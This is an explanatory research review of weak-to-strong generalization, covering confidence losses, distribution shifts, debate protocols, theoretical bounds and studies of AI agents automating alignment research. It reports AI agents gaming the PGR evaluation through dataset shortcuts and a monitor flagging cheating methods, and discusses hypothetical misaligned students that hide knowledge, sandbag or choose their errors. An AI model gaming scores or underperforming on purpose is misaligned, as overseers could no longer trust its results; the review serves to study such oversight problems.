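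The confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. A GPT-2-level supervisor thus brought GPT-4 close to the performance of GPT-3.5. For smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than plain training. It also lowered performance on some datasets where larger models score worse even with correct labels, as expected of a method that reinforces the student's existing predictions.

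### Errors that are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues name two ways their experiment differs from supervising a superhuman model. Both probably make today's PGR too high.

Future models may find it easier to imitate their supervisors' mistakes than the students in these experiments did. A model that has read a vast amount of human writing will be good at predicting what people think, including what they get wrong. The students here were supervised by small language models, which they had no such practice at predicting. They still copied some errors, since they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 85%, the two must share a wrong answer on at least 15%. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, but that trend might reverse for a superhuman model with human supervisors.

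To make the weak supervisor trivially easy to imitate, the researchers added a sentence to every question stating the supervisor's answer. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence loss. The student's knowledge and the rest of each question were unchanged, so the high scores in the main experiment depended on the supervisor being hard to imitate.

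The pattern of errors also matters, even when the number of errors is fixed. The researchers made several sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong on different questions. Students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, because there was no pattern to learn, but they quickly learned to repeat errors that fell on the longest questions. Human errors on hard questions are unlikely to be random, so a PGR measured with one kind of weak supervisor may not carry over to another.

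A student that repeats its supervisor's errors may still have the right answer in its internal activity. Burns and colleagues tested this by training a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, on correct labels. The probe was right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% after the model had been fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for training the whole model on correct labels. Fine-tuning on weak labels had made the correct answers easier to extract, and the probe did noticeably better than the student's own output. But training the probe required correct labels, which a supervisor of a superhuman model would not have.

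### Answers the model may already have seen

The second difference is that GPT-4's pretraining data probably included, in some form, simple science questions much like those in the experiment. The abilities that matter most in a superhuman model may not appear in any text, because the model could have acquired them through reinforcement learning or other training that doesn't imitate people. Burns and colleagues expect such abilities to be harder to elicit.

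Some evidence suggests that the knowledge in today's models is easy to elicit. When the researchers put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, the largest models did about as well as models fine-tuned on thousands of weak labels, though fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better. The researchers suspect that earlier exposure to the answers helps prompting more than fine-tuning.

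"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also reports an experiment on images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were built on DINO models, which learn from pictures without labels, so they could not have seen the answers in pretraining. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, the accuracy it reached when trained on correct labels. A more capable student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was therefore 58% for the first and 42% for the second. These results suggest that weak labels can elicit knowledge that nobody stated to the model. But people classify photographs well, so the experiment can't show what happens with concepts that people don't have.

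### Variants that failed

EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment with small open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that could show a difference. The researchers then tried to improve on plain training in several ways:

- They had the student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement.
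- They tried three changes to the loss. The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant. The other two changes were no more convincing.
- They trained simple classifiers on the student's internal activity and used them to answer questions directly, to discard doubtful labels or to replace labels. All of these did worse than plain training on many datasets.

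The confidence loss may have needed a larger student, since Burns and colleagues had also seen little effect at roughly these sizes. They also found that adding noise to the labels, restricting how far the student's weights could change, and averaging its weights over training did not help. Keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

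EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already elicit nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. That would explain why the variants failed, but it is also possible that the student knew more and none of them elicited it. The results also varied so much between datasets that EleutherAI thinks developers would need to check whether a particular model had generalised as they wanted. This check requires a source of truth "more reliable than naive human supervision", but weak-to-strong training was meant to work without one.

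### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

In the original experiment, the supervisor labelled the same kind of data it had learned from. Real supervisors will also have to judge unfamiliar material. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, give the example of a radiologist who misreads scans from a new machine. They trained AlexNet on ordinary photographs, then used its labels for blurred or otherwise corrupted ones to train a DINO student. On 11 of 19 types of corruption, the student did worse than AlexNet.

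They also tested shifts that occur in practice, and compared plain training with their own method, RAVEN, which uses several weak supervisors. RAVEN first trains the student on examples where the supervisors all agree, then adjusts each supervisor's weight as the student learns.

| Share of images classified correctly | Weak supervisor | Student, plain training | Student, RAVEN | Strong ceiling |
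|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, no shift | 54.9% | 66.8% | 67.9% | 74.5% |
| Wildlife photographs, new camera locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue samples, new hospitals | 66.9% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images, different dates | 26.2% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 59.7% |

Without a shift, plain training had a PGR of about 61%. Across the three shifted datasets, average PGR was 1.8% with plain training and 16.1% with RAVEN. Jeon and colleagues describe RAVEN as a 55% improvement over the best alternative with the same number of supervisors, but PGR rose only from 10.4% to 16.1%, and accuracy by less than two points. With RAVEN, the student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor without seeing any correct labels. In the main tests, however, the supervisors were copies of one model that differed only in their random starting points, so they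 were much more alike than a group of human experts would be.

A student can fail to beat its supervisor even with unlimited weak labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) shows this for a simple mathematical model in which some features, such as the background of a photograph, usually accompany the right answer without determining it. The failure can occur when these features accompany the right answer more often, or less often, in the supervisor's training data than in the student's.

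### Choosing which labels to use

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* starts from the idea that a strong model should not learn from weak labels on questions it can already answer. The researchers used other datasets with known answers to train the strong model to predict whether its own answer would be correct. When the predicted probability was above 0.8, they trained the model on its own answer. Otherwise they used the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions.

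When GPT-2 supervised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised PGR from 46% to 65% on science questions, from 4% to 15% on yes-or-no reading questions and from 21% to 35% on everyday reasoning. On the yes-or-no questions, the confidence loss had a PGR of −11%, so the student did worse than GPT-2. With a stronger supervisor, its PGR was 33%. Burns and colleagues had found the loss most useful when the gap between supervisor and student was large, so their average is not a reliable guide to results on a single dataset.

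The selective method needs correct labels on other tasks, which a supervisor could reasonably have. The researchers found that a model's predictions about its own knowledge carried over from one subject to another and from easier to harder questions. They could check this only on questions with known answers.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* used a two-stage method to train the students that beat the strong ceiling. In the first stage, the weak model answers each mathematics question ten times, and the researchers train the strong model only on questions where the most common answer appears often enough. This filtering makes the labels more accurate but removes many hard questions. In the second stage, the newly trained strong model answers the discarded questions, and the researchers add its most consistent answers to the training data. They then train the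 original strong model again on the combined set.

When Llama 3 8B supervised Llama 3 70B on school mathematics problems, PGR was 7% with plain training and 120.5% with both stages. The supervisor scored 74.8% and the ceiling was 80.4%, so raising accuracy from 75.2% to 81.5% increased PGR by 113 points.

These are also the best results from many settings. With DeepSeek models on harder problems, PGR after the first stage alone ranged from 7% to 120%, depending on how consistent the weak model's answers had to be. A supervisor without an answer key could not just pick the best threshold, and the researchers leave automatic threshold selection to later work. When they retested 13 of the DeepSeek students on about 5,000 problems instead of 500, PGR fell for 12 of them, and the highest original score dropped from 127% to 107%.

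A few students still beat the ceiling on the larger test. This may be because the supervisors were extensively trained chat models that wrote out their reasoning. The students may have learned more from these worked solutions than the ceiling model did from the reference answers. In a version of the school mathematics test with answers but no reasoning, the student did worse than its supervisor.

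### Using debate to improve the labels

Other researchers have tried to correct the labels before the student sees them. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), two additional models debate whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. After several rounds, the weak model reads both sides' final explanations and labels the answer, and the student trains on these labels. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) used debates between copies of a strong model as extra context when training the weak one, and combined several weak models to cope with long arguments. They report better results on the same kinds of language task that Burns and colleagues used.

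Debate changes the supervisor as well as the student, so PGR depends on which supervisor score is used as the baseline. Suppose a weak supervisor scores 60 alone and 70 after reading debates, a student trained on the improved labels scores 76, and the ceiling is 80. PGR is 80% measured from the original supervisor and 60% measured from the improved one. The first figure measures the benefit of the whole procedure, and the second measures how far the student improved on its labels. The earlier questions about honesty also apply here, because the weak model is now judging debates.

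### A student with no stake in the answer

For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues replaced the student's final layer with one that outputs a number for each of the two possible labels. The student marks answers as right or wrong and gains nothing from any particular mistake. When it makes a mistake, it probably lacks the relevant knowledge or has learned to repeat the supervisor's error. The usual mathematical explanations of its success don't involve motives either. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater capacity, stronger constraints on the student's training, and stopping training before the student learns the supervisor's errors.

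Burns and colleagues openly assume that base models will be highly intelligent but have no long-term goals, and so will not deceive anyone. They plan to elicit concepts from such a model, such as whether a statement is true or a program is safe to run, and use them to train a more independent system. If the assumption is right, performance gap recovered (PGR) measures much of what the plan needs, because the remaining difficulty is to get knowledge out of a model that has no reason to hide it. But a high PGR is not evidence for the assumption, because the experiments include no model that violates it.

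The assumption matters more for the methods that raise PGR the most. The confidence loss reinforces the student's answers when they differ from the supervisor's labels, and the selective method replaces some of those labels with the student's own. Both methods are sensible if the student's answers are honest and usually better than the labels. If a misaligned student favoured certain wrong answers, these methods could prevent the supervisor's labels from correcting them.

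*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) warns that a misaligned weak supervisor could pass its misalignment on to the strong model, but does not test this.

Some two-stage students beat their ceilings, which suggests that training on correct labels can fail to bring out everything a strong model can do, even when the model isn't deliberately underperforming. A ceiling that is too low therefore doesn't by itself indicate deliberate underperformance.

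A low PGR is just as hard to interpret. When Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's opinion to each question, their students copied it because that was the easiest way to match the labels, much as the imaginary AI system reports what a person watching the camera would believe. A model that copied its supervisor to hide what it knew would get the same score.

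## AI agents told to maximise the performance gap recovered

In the original weak-to-strong experiments, performance gap recovered (PGR) was lowest when the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a task of this kind to a team of AI agents, which designed and ran their own experiments to raise PGR. The agents reached 0.97, compared with the 0.23 that two of the researchers had reached by tuning methods by hand.

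The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer model with about eight times as many parameters. Each example contained two replies to the same message, and the model had to pick the better one. Some test examples came from the same datasets as the training data, and the rest came from two others.

For the human baseline, the two researchers spent seven days on four existing methods. These were plain training on the weak labels, training on only the most confident labels, unsupervised elicitation (getting answers out of the strong model without labels), and training the strong model to write critiques that help the weak model judge.

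The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each could write code, train models, and share findings and programs with the others. The researchers kept the correct labels out of the agents' workspaces. An agent could send predictions any number of times to a server, which returned their PGR. The agents worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

People still chose each agent's starting point. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says that one agent's instructions suggested interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, while another's suggested giving some training examples more weight. Without these hints, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, lists this human help among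 the caveats to the result. But the agents did worse when the researchers went further and prescribed a fixed sequence of steps.

### Where one of the methods gets its answers

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, uses expectation-maximisation. This is a statistical technique for data in which something important is missing, here the correct labels. It alternates between estimating the missing labels and using those estimates to improve the model that produces them. The method works like this:

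1. Ask the strong model, before any training, which reply is better. Repeat the question with different wordings and with the replies in both orders, and record how strongly the model leans each way.
2. Estimate how reliable the weak supervisor is on each example. The estimate uses the supervisor's confidence, the strong model's average opinion, how much that opinion changes with the wording, and whether the two models agree.
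3. Combine the weak label with the strong model's opinion to get a probability that each reply is better.
4. Train the student on these probabilities.
5. Use the trained student's predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's reliability and recalculate the probabilities. Do two rounds of training and recalculation.

The third step uses Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 0.8 probability of being better, the supervisor prefers reply B, and the method estimates that the supervisor is right 70% of the time on examples like this one. The new probability for A is

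(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

The student therefore learns to prefer A, although the supervisor's label was B. It would learn to prefer B only if the supervisor were right more than 80% of the time. If the method estimates that the supervisor is no better than chance, the label has no effect and the probability of A stays at the strong model's original 0.8.

The strong model also influences how much weight the method gives the supervisor's labels. Three of the four quantities in the second step depend on the strong model's predictions. With no correct labels to check against, the method estimates the supervisor's reliability largely from how well its labels fit those predictions. If the strong model confidently favours a certain kind of wrong answer, the method may rate the supervisor as unreliable on exactly those examples. Discounting labels that conflict with the strong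 model corrects the supervisor's mistakes when the model is cooperative and usually more accurate than the supervisor. If the model is misaligned, the risk is the same as with the confidence loss, except that here the method itself sets how far to override the labels.

The study describes four other methods in detail, and they rely on the strong model to different degrees.

| Method | PGR | What the weak supervisor contributes | What the strong model contributes |
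|---|---|---|---|
| Truth direction and consistency | 0.93 | Labels for a first round of training, and a check on which end of the direction means "better" | A direction in its internal activity that seems to track which reply is better, and the consistency of its answers |
| Expectation-maximisation | 0.78 | Labels and its confidence in them | Its opinion of each pair, before and after training |
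| Overlap density | 0.75 | Labels | Internal representations that help decide which half of the labels to keep |
| Two-stage curriculum | 0.68 | Labels, with the most confident ones used first | Nothing beyond ordinary training |
| Learnability weighting | 0.62 | Starting labels | Revised labels from trained copies, and how much it learns from each example |

The last stage of the 0.93 method uses no labels. It tries small random changes to the student and moves towards those that make the student's answers more confident and less dependent on the order of the replies. The two lowest-scoring methods in the table don't use the untrained strong model's judgments. These five selected examples show that a high PGR need not come from the weak labels, but they can't establish that relying on the strong model raises PGR. Wen and colleagues say that they allowed a wider range of elicitation methods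 than Burns and colleagues had, including methods that don't depend on generalising from weak labels.

### Transfer to mathematics, code and a larger model

To test whether the agents' ideas worked beyond chat data, the researchers applied two of the ideas to new tasks, judging whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct and judging whether programs were correct. They allowed themselves to tune each method's settings but not to add or remove parts of it.

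The best method transferred to both tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code result was about half the score on chat data but double the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. The researchers attribute this to its heavy reliance on the answers the strong model gave before training, which were much less accurate on code.

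The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat replies people find helpful. The best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but in the full study it is the expectation-maximisation method, whose PGR was 0.78. The method that reached 0.97 may therefore never have been tested at production scale.

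According to Wen and colleagues, the trial failed because the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels. For example, if the strong model gives reply A a probability of only 0.52, and a supervisor who is right 70% of the time prefers B, the arithmetic above gives A a new probability of about 0.32. The student still learns to prefer B, so the method does little more than soften the original label.

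The researchers suspect that they failed to elicit Sonnet 4's best answers. They had asked it to choose A or B immediately, and did not try letting it reason first. That is plausible, but this trial cannot establish whether Sonnet 4 could have given better answers. The researchers attribute both failures, on code and on Sonnet 4, to the quality of the strong model's immediate answers. This suggests that the methods work by extracting answers that are already easy to obtain, and have little to offer when those answers are poor.

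### High scores without any supervision

The agents had found ways to score well on the mathematics and code data without using the weak supervisor or the strong model's knowledge, so they did not develop their methods on that data. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was often the correct one. In code, the candidate programs came from several language models, and agents could group them by the model that had probably written them and find groups that were correct more often. The researchers had tried to remove such patterns in advance, for example by giving the harder coding questions as many correct programs as incorrect ones.

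PGR is calculated from three test scores, regardless of how the student reached its answers, so it cannot distinguish these shortcuts from successful supervision. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60, the strong ceiling is 80, and a rule that always accepts the most common answer scores 78. That rule has a PGR of 0.9, even though it ignores the supervisor's labels and requires no understanding of mathematics.

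Researchers often look for shortcuts with an out-of-distribution test, which uses data that deliberately differs from the training data. Here the mathematics test used problems from a different source, and the code test used harder problems. Some methods that exploited patterns in the data still passed. Presumably the new problems shared those patterns, since a common answer can be a good guess on both easy and hard problems. Wen and colleagues recommend giving agents several kinds of data while they search, then testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

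The researchers used the chat data for the main experiment because it was harder to exploit. Even so, the 0.97 probably overestimates how well the method would do on fresh examples. The agents could see their test scores and try again, so the researchers acknowledge that "essentially our test set is a validation set", meaning data used to choose between methods instead of to measure the final result. When agents pick the method with the best of many noisy scores, that score is partly due to luck. The 0.94 on mathematics is better evidence because the agents had not developed the method on that data.

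Agents also gamed the evaluation in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Anthropic says these entries do not invalidate the results, because the team detected and disqualified them. It adds that people will need to inspect automated researchers' methods as well as their scores.

Even a search without cheating needs the ground truth to calculate PGR. That is reasonable while looking for a method, as long as the finished method doesn't need correct labels. But a supervisor would then have to trust the method on tasks where nobody can calculate PGR, and the failures on code and on Sonnet 4 are reasons to be cautious about doing so.

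### Whether the agents outperformed the researchers

A post on the forum LessWrong, *takes on automating alignment*, argues that people could have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments. The two researchers had a week and only tuned existing methods, while the agents had 800 hours and could invent new ones. The researchers' score of 0.23 is therefore a baseline for a modest amount of human work, and doesn't show what people would achieve with the same resources. The post is still enthusiastic about automating this kind of research, as long as researchers design the tests carefully.

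Anthropic's case for the agents depends partly on that difference in volume. At $22 an hour, agents can try so many ideas that they may not need a researcher's sense of which are promising. Anthropic also says the result is "certainly not a sign" that current models are general-purpose alignment scientists, because the team chose a problem with a single objective score.

The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* gives the production trial more weight, and its headline says that the results "vanished in production". This slightly overstates the evidence. The trial found that one method failed to help one larger model when its opinion was elicited in one way, which doesn't undermine the results on the small models. But the trial is the only evidence about a production model, and it does not support the idea that the gains would carry over.

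Researchers also disagree more broadly about how much of alignment research can be scored. Jan Leike, one of the study's co-authors, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that PGR has made progress measurable in scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and unsupervised elicitation, so automated researchers could advance these areas even if they lack good judgement about harder questions. Anthropic also hopes to use better weak-to-strong methods to train agents to assess research that has no objective score. This plan requires methods that make good use of weak supervision, because a method that achieves a high PGR by exploiting a pattern in a particular dataset would be useless for this purpose.

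Bowkis and colleagues use the study as an example of an early stage of automation, in which agents optimise a metric and people judge whether it still reflects what they care about. They expect agents eventually to invent measures like PGR themselves, which would leave much of that judgement to the agents. A reader replying to Leike's essay adds that closely related models are likely to make the same mistakes, with no independent group to catch them. The agents in this study converged on similar ideas when left to choose their own directions, which makes nine copies of one model a poor substitute for nine independent researchers, though it doesn't show that the agents shared the same blind spots.

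### Agents that reduce unwanted behaviour

Four months later, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a different target, which was to reduce alignment failures in a small model. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for training methods to correct each of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Their score was the share of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect result that the training closed. It combined three to five benchmarks and was zero unless the model improved on every one. The researchers rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, and they barred agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

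The first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced the behaviour in almost all simulated conversations designed to provoke it. On the seven failures for which 28 experienced researchers proposed ideas, the best agent method beat the best human one. But the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and none of these was reported as a best method.

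This score is closer than PGR to what people want from alignment, because it measures whether a model stops doing something harmful, and the capability tests make it harder to score well by damaging the model. The perfect score is also fixed in advance, so a model can't lower the target by underperforming, as it can with PGR's strong ceiling. But the experiment has no weak supervisor. The benchmarks cover failures that people already know how to recognise, and Chen and colleagues contrast them with harder problems such as scalable oversight.

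In a smaller trial, the researchers had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in simulated conversations covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The agents again had a score to follow, so the trial shows that a weaker model can help correct measured failures in a stronger one, but not that it can find unmeasured ones. The researchers did not test whether any of these improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

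## What the mathematical results assume about the strong model

The AI agents found their methods by trial and error, guided by a score. Theorists have instead tried to prove when weak supervision must succeed. A proof covers every case that meets its conditions, even untested ones, so it matters whether a misaligned model could meet those conditions.

### Why a student can beat its supervisor

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions a student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. Their theorem is about tasks where the answer is a number, such as predicting how soluble a molecule is. It measures both error and disagreement as an average squared difference:

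student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor

If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12.

The proof treats every possible set of predictions as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between their predictions. The student can reach only some of these points, because fine-tuning in this model changes only the network's last layer. Suppose the reachable points form a floor, with the truth somewhere on it and the supervisor above it. Training moves the student to the point on the floor nearest the supervisor, which is directly below it. The lines from there to the supervisor and to the truth meet at a right angle, so by Pythagoras' theorem the supervisor's error (0.20) is the sum of the squared distance between student and supervisor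 (0.08) and the student's error (0.12). If the floor has edges, the angle can be wider than a right angle, and the student's error is then below 0.12.

The student removes the part of the supervisor's error that it cannot reproduce and keeps the rest. If it can reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly, the disagreement between student and supervisor is zero, and the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

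The theorem has four conditions:

- The loss is squared error.
- The functions available to the student form a convex set, which means that a blend of any two of them is also available. This is true of a linear last layer.
- The correct function is one of them.
- Training finds the available function closest to the supervisor's labels across all possible data, not just a sample.

The first theorem places no condition on the supervisor, whose labels can be wrong in any way. A second theorem relaxes the last two conditions by adding error terms, which shrink as the student's representation improves and the amount of data grows. These terms can be large. In a test on molecules, one supervisor's error minus its disagreement with the student was −0.89, though a squared error can't be negative, and the student's actual error was 1.39.

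Charikar and colleagues also swapped the roles, using a deeper network to label data for a shallower one. The disagreement between the two then matched how much worse the student was than its supervisor. Disagreement therefore indicates improvement only if the student can represent the correct function, and someone without the correct answers may be unable to check whether it can.

### Classification and calibration

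In most weak-to-strong experiments, the model chooses between labels rather than predicting a number. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the bound to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The correct function must still be available, and the set of functions must still be convex.

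The results also require reversing the usual training objective, so that it mainly penalises the student for giving high probability to labels that get low probability from its supervisor. In ordinary training, the main penalty is for giving low probability to labels the supervisor rates as likely. Standard classifiers do not form a convex set, so Mulgund and Pabbaraju average k of them. This adds an error term that shrinks as 1/√k, provided the classifiers avoid extreme probabilities.

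On real text and images, students had a lower loss than their supervisors, but the improvement was smaller than the disagreement between the two. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of this shortfall to the fact that the strong models could not represent the tasks exactly, even when trained on correct labels. Their guarantee also covers loss, not accuracy, and a student can lower its loss by becoming more confident in answers that were already right. Researchers usually calculate performance gap recovered (PGR) from accuracy, so the theorem does not guarantee any particular PGR.

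Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied classification and assumed that models never give any label zero probability. They proved that the student's loss differs from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement between the two models. Training on weak labels is meant to reduce that disagreement, and the more it does so, the less the student can improve on the supervisor.

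They state a similar bound for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The bound implies that a student that closely imitates its supervisor will be about as well calibrated. As stated, it seems to need a further condition. Suppose half the correct answers are "yes" and the supervisor gives "yes" a 50% chance on every question, so it is perfectly calibrated. A student that gives "yes" a 51% chance when "yes" is correct and a 49% chance when it isn't would almost match the supervisor. But it would be badly calibrated, because "yes" is correct every time the student gives it a 51% chance. On their scale, its calibration error is 0.98, while the bound allows about 0.03.

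### What the student already knows

These bounds take the strong model's representation as given. Other work studies how weak labels bring out knowledge from pretraining. *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization* models the problem as transferring a hidden concept from the weak model to the strong one. It proves that plain fine-tuning on weak labels has fundamental limits in this setting, and that a method that refines the labels can overcome them.

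Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed a small network learning to predict a reward. The reward is a sum of parts, one for each task, and each part depends on a single direction in the space of inputs. Pretraining has narrowed the strong model's search to a small region of that space that contains the right direction for the task, but the model has not yet learned the direction itself. The weak model has nearly learned it. They proved that the strong model learns the direction when trained on a transformed version of the weak model's outputs.

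The number of examples needed depends on the size of the region, not the whole space. For a 100-dimensional region in a space of 10,000 dimensions, the number is about 100^1.5 = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Without knowledge of the region, any method needs on the order of 10,000. The theorem also requires almost all training inputs to come from that region and the task's reward to be a symmetric polynomial. The weak model's errors limit how close the student can get to the right direction.

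In the same setting, the student kept its knowledge of other tasks if enough of the network was devoted to them, while ordinary fine-tuning on the true reward could erase related knowledge. But ordinary fine-tuning also drew its inputs from the whole space, so the comparison does not show that weak labels protected the other knowledge.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies weak-to-strong training with and without pretraining. The task has no simple linear or quadratic pattern to learn from, and the number of examples is proportional to the number of dimensions. A strong model that starts from random parameters learns essentially nothing, even from correct labels, and does worse than its weak supervisor. If pretraining has put the model close enough to the correct answer, training on weak labels brings it closer until the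 supervisor's bias stops further progress.

For this to work, the pretraining data must contain a detectable signal related to the task, the supervisor must be better than chance, and the learning rate must be small enough. For three common types of network, the proof guarantees success only if the model starts within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the correct direction, though simulations worked from as far away as about 50 degrees. The researchers also tested hundreds of pretraining checkpoints from two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo, and only the later ones beat their supervisors. Other theorists have shown that a student can beat its supervisor without pretraining in some settings.

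### A student that chooses its errors

In all these proofs, the student is a function that training fits to labels. Its knowledge is a set of available functions, or a direction or region in a space, and its answers cannot misrepresent that knowledge. The disagreement bound holds even if the supervisor gives the worst possible labels, but it assumes that the student always moves to the reachable point nearest to those labels. Charikar and colleagues note that, under this assumption, any disagreement is "in the correct direction".

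If nothing constrained where the student disagreed with its supervisor, its predictions could move away from the supervisor's in any direction. With a supervisor's error of 0.20, the same disagreement of 0.08 could leave the student with an error anywhere from about 0.03, or (√0.20 − √0.08)², to about 0.53, or (√0.20 + √0.08)², depending on the direction.

The two-sided limit on classification loss depends only on how close the two models' answers are, so it gives some protection even against a student that deliberately chooses its errors. But it limits only the average loss on one kind of data. A student could still agree with its supervisor almost everywhere and give wrong answers in a few cases that mattered, or behave differently on other data.

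### Debate as an interactive proof

Debate theory instead assumes that the strong model may lie, as in an interactive proof, where a limited verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. The protocol must make the verifier accept true claims and reject false ones whatever a dishonest prover does.

Irving and colleagues used this idea in 2018 to argue that debate could greatly extend what a limited judge can decide. They replaced the human judge with an efficient algorithm, which can answer questions that are easy to solve on its own. If one model proposes answers, the algorithm can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check. If two models debate optimally, it can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

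One example is counting the prime numbers below 1,000, of which there are 168. Suppose Alice tells a judge that there are 170. She must also say how many are below 500. If she gives the correct figure, 95, she implies that there are 75 between 500 and 1,000, but there are 73. Bob points to that half, Alice splits it again, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. About 330 rounds would be enough for all the primes below a hundred-digit number, although no judge could count them. Alice's best strategy is to give the right total at the start.

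The debate works only if Bob can tell which half contains the false count, so the theorem assumes optimal play. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real models to solve all such problems.

Debaters came closer to optimal play in a small experiment with handwritten digits. Two players took turns revealing six pixels of a digit to the judge, an image classifier. One player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. A search program with full access to the judge chose their moves, and the liar was counted as the winner if it could win with any of the nine wrong digits. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels, 88.9% after a debate, and 74.4% after a debate in which the liar did not have to commit to one wrong digit in advance. Letting the liar win with any wrong digit is a harder test than assigning it a single wrong answer,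 as most later experimenters did, but the players could not lie about the colour of a pixel.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano identified a problem with this approach while running debates between people about physics. A dishonest debater could break a false claim into many plausible steps, so that both sides knew there was a mistake somewhere but neither could find it. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

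In an example from cryptography, a very large number N is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that N is not prime, but finding its factors could take longer than anyone can wait. Alice claims that N is prime because it has no factor between 2 and some number X, and none between X and the square root of N. Bob knows that one of these two statements is false, but to tell which, he would have to do a calculation that neither of them can manage.

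Bob can only say that there is a mistake somewhere. A dishonest Bob could say the same about a long and correct argument, so the judge cannot rely on his word alone. The original theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both players have unlimited computing power.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed that assumption for arguments that a model can write out in full. In a simple version, the protocol works like this:

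1. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could check individually.
2. Bob names one step that he considers wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

An honest player needs little more computing power than it takes to carry out the argument once, even against an opponent with unlimited power. Bob can redo Alice's steps until he finds the false one if she is lying, and an honest Alice only has to carry out the steps correctly, because any step Bob chooses will then pass.

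People often disagree about individual steps, so in another version Alice also predicts how human raters will judge each one. For example, she might review studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and leave one out, predicting that three-quarters of raters would call that study clearly flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks the raters, and Alice wins if her prediction is close enough.

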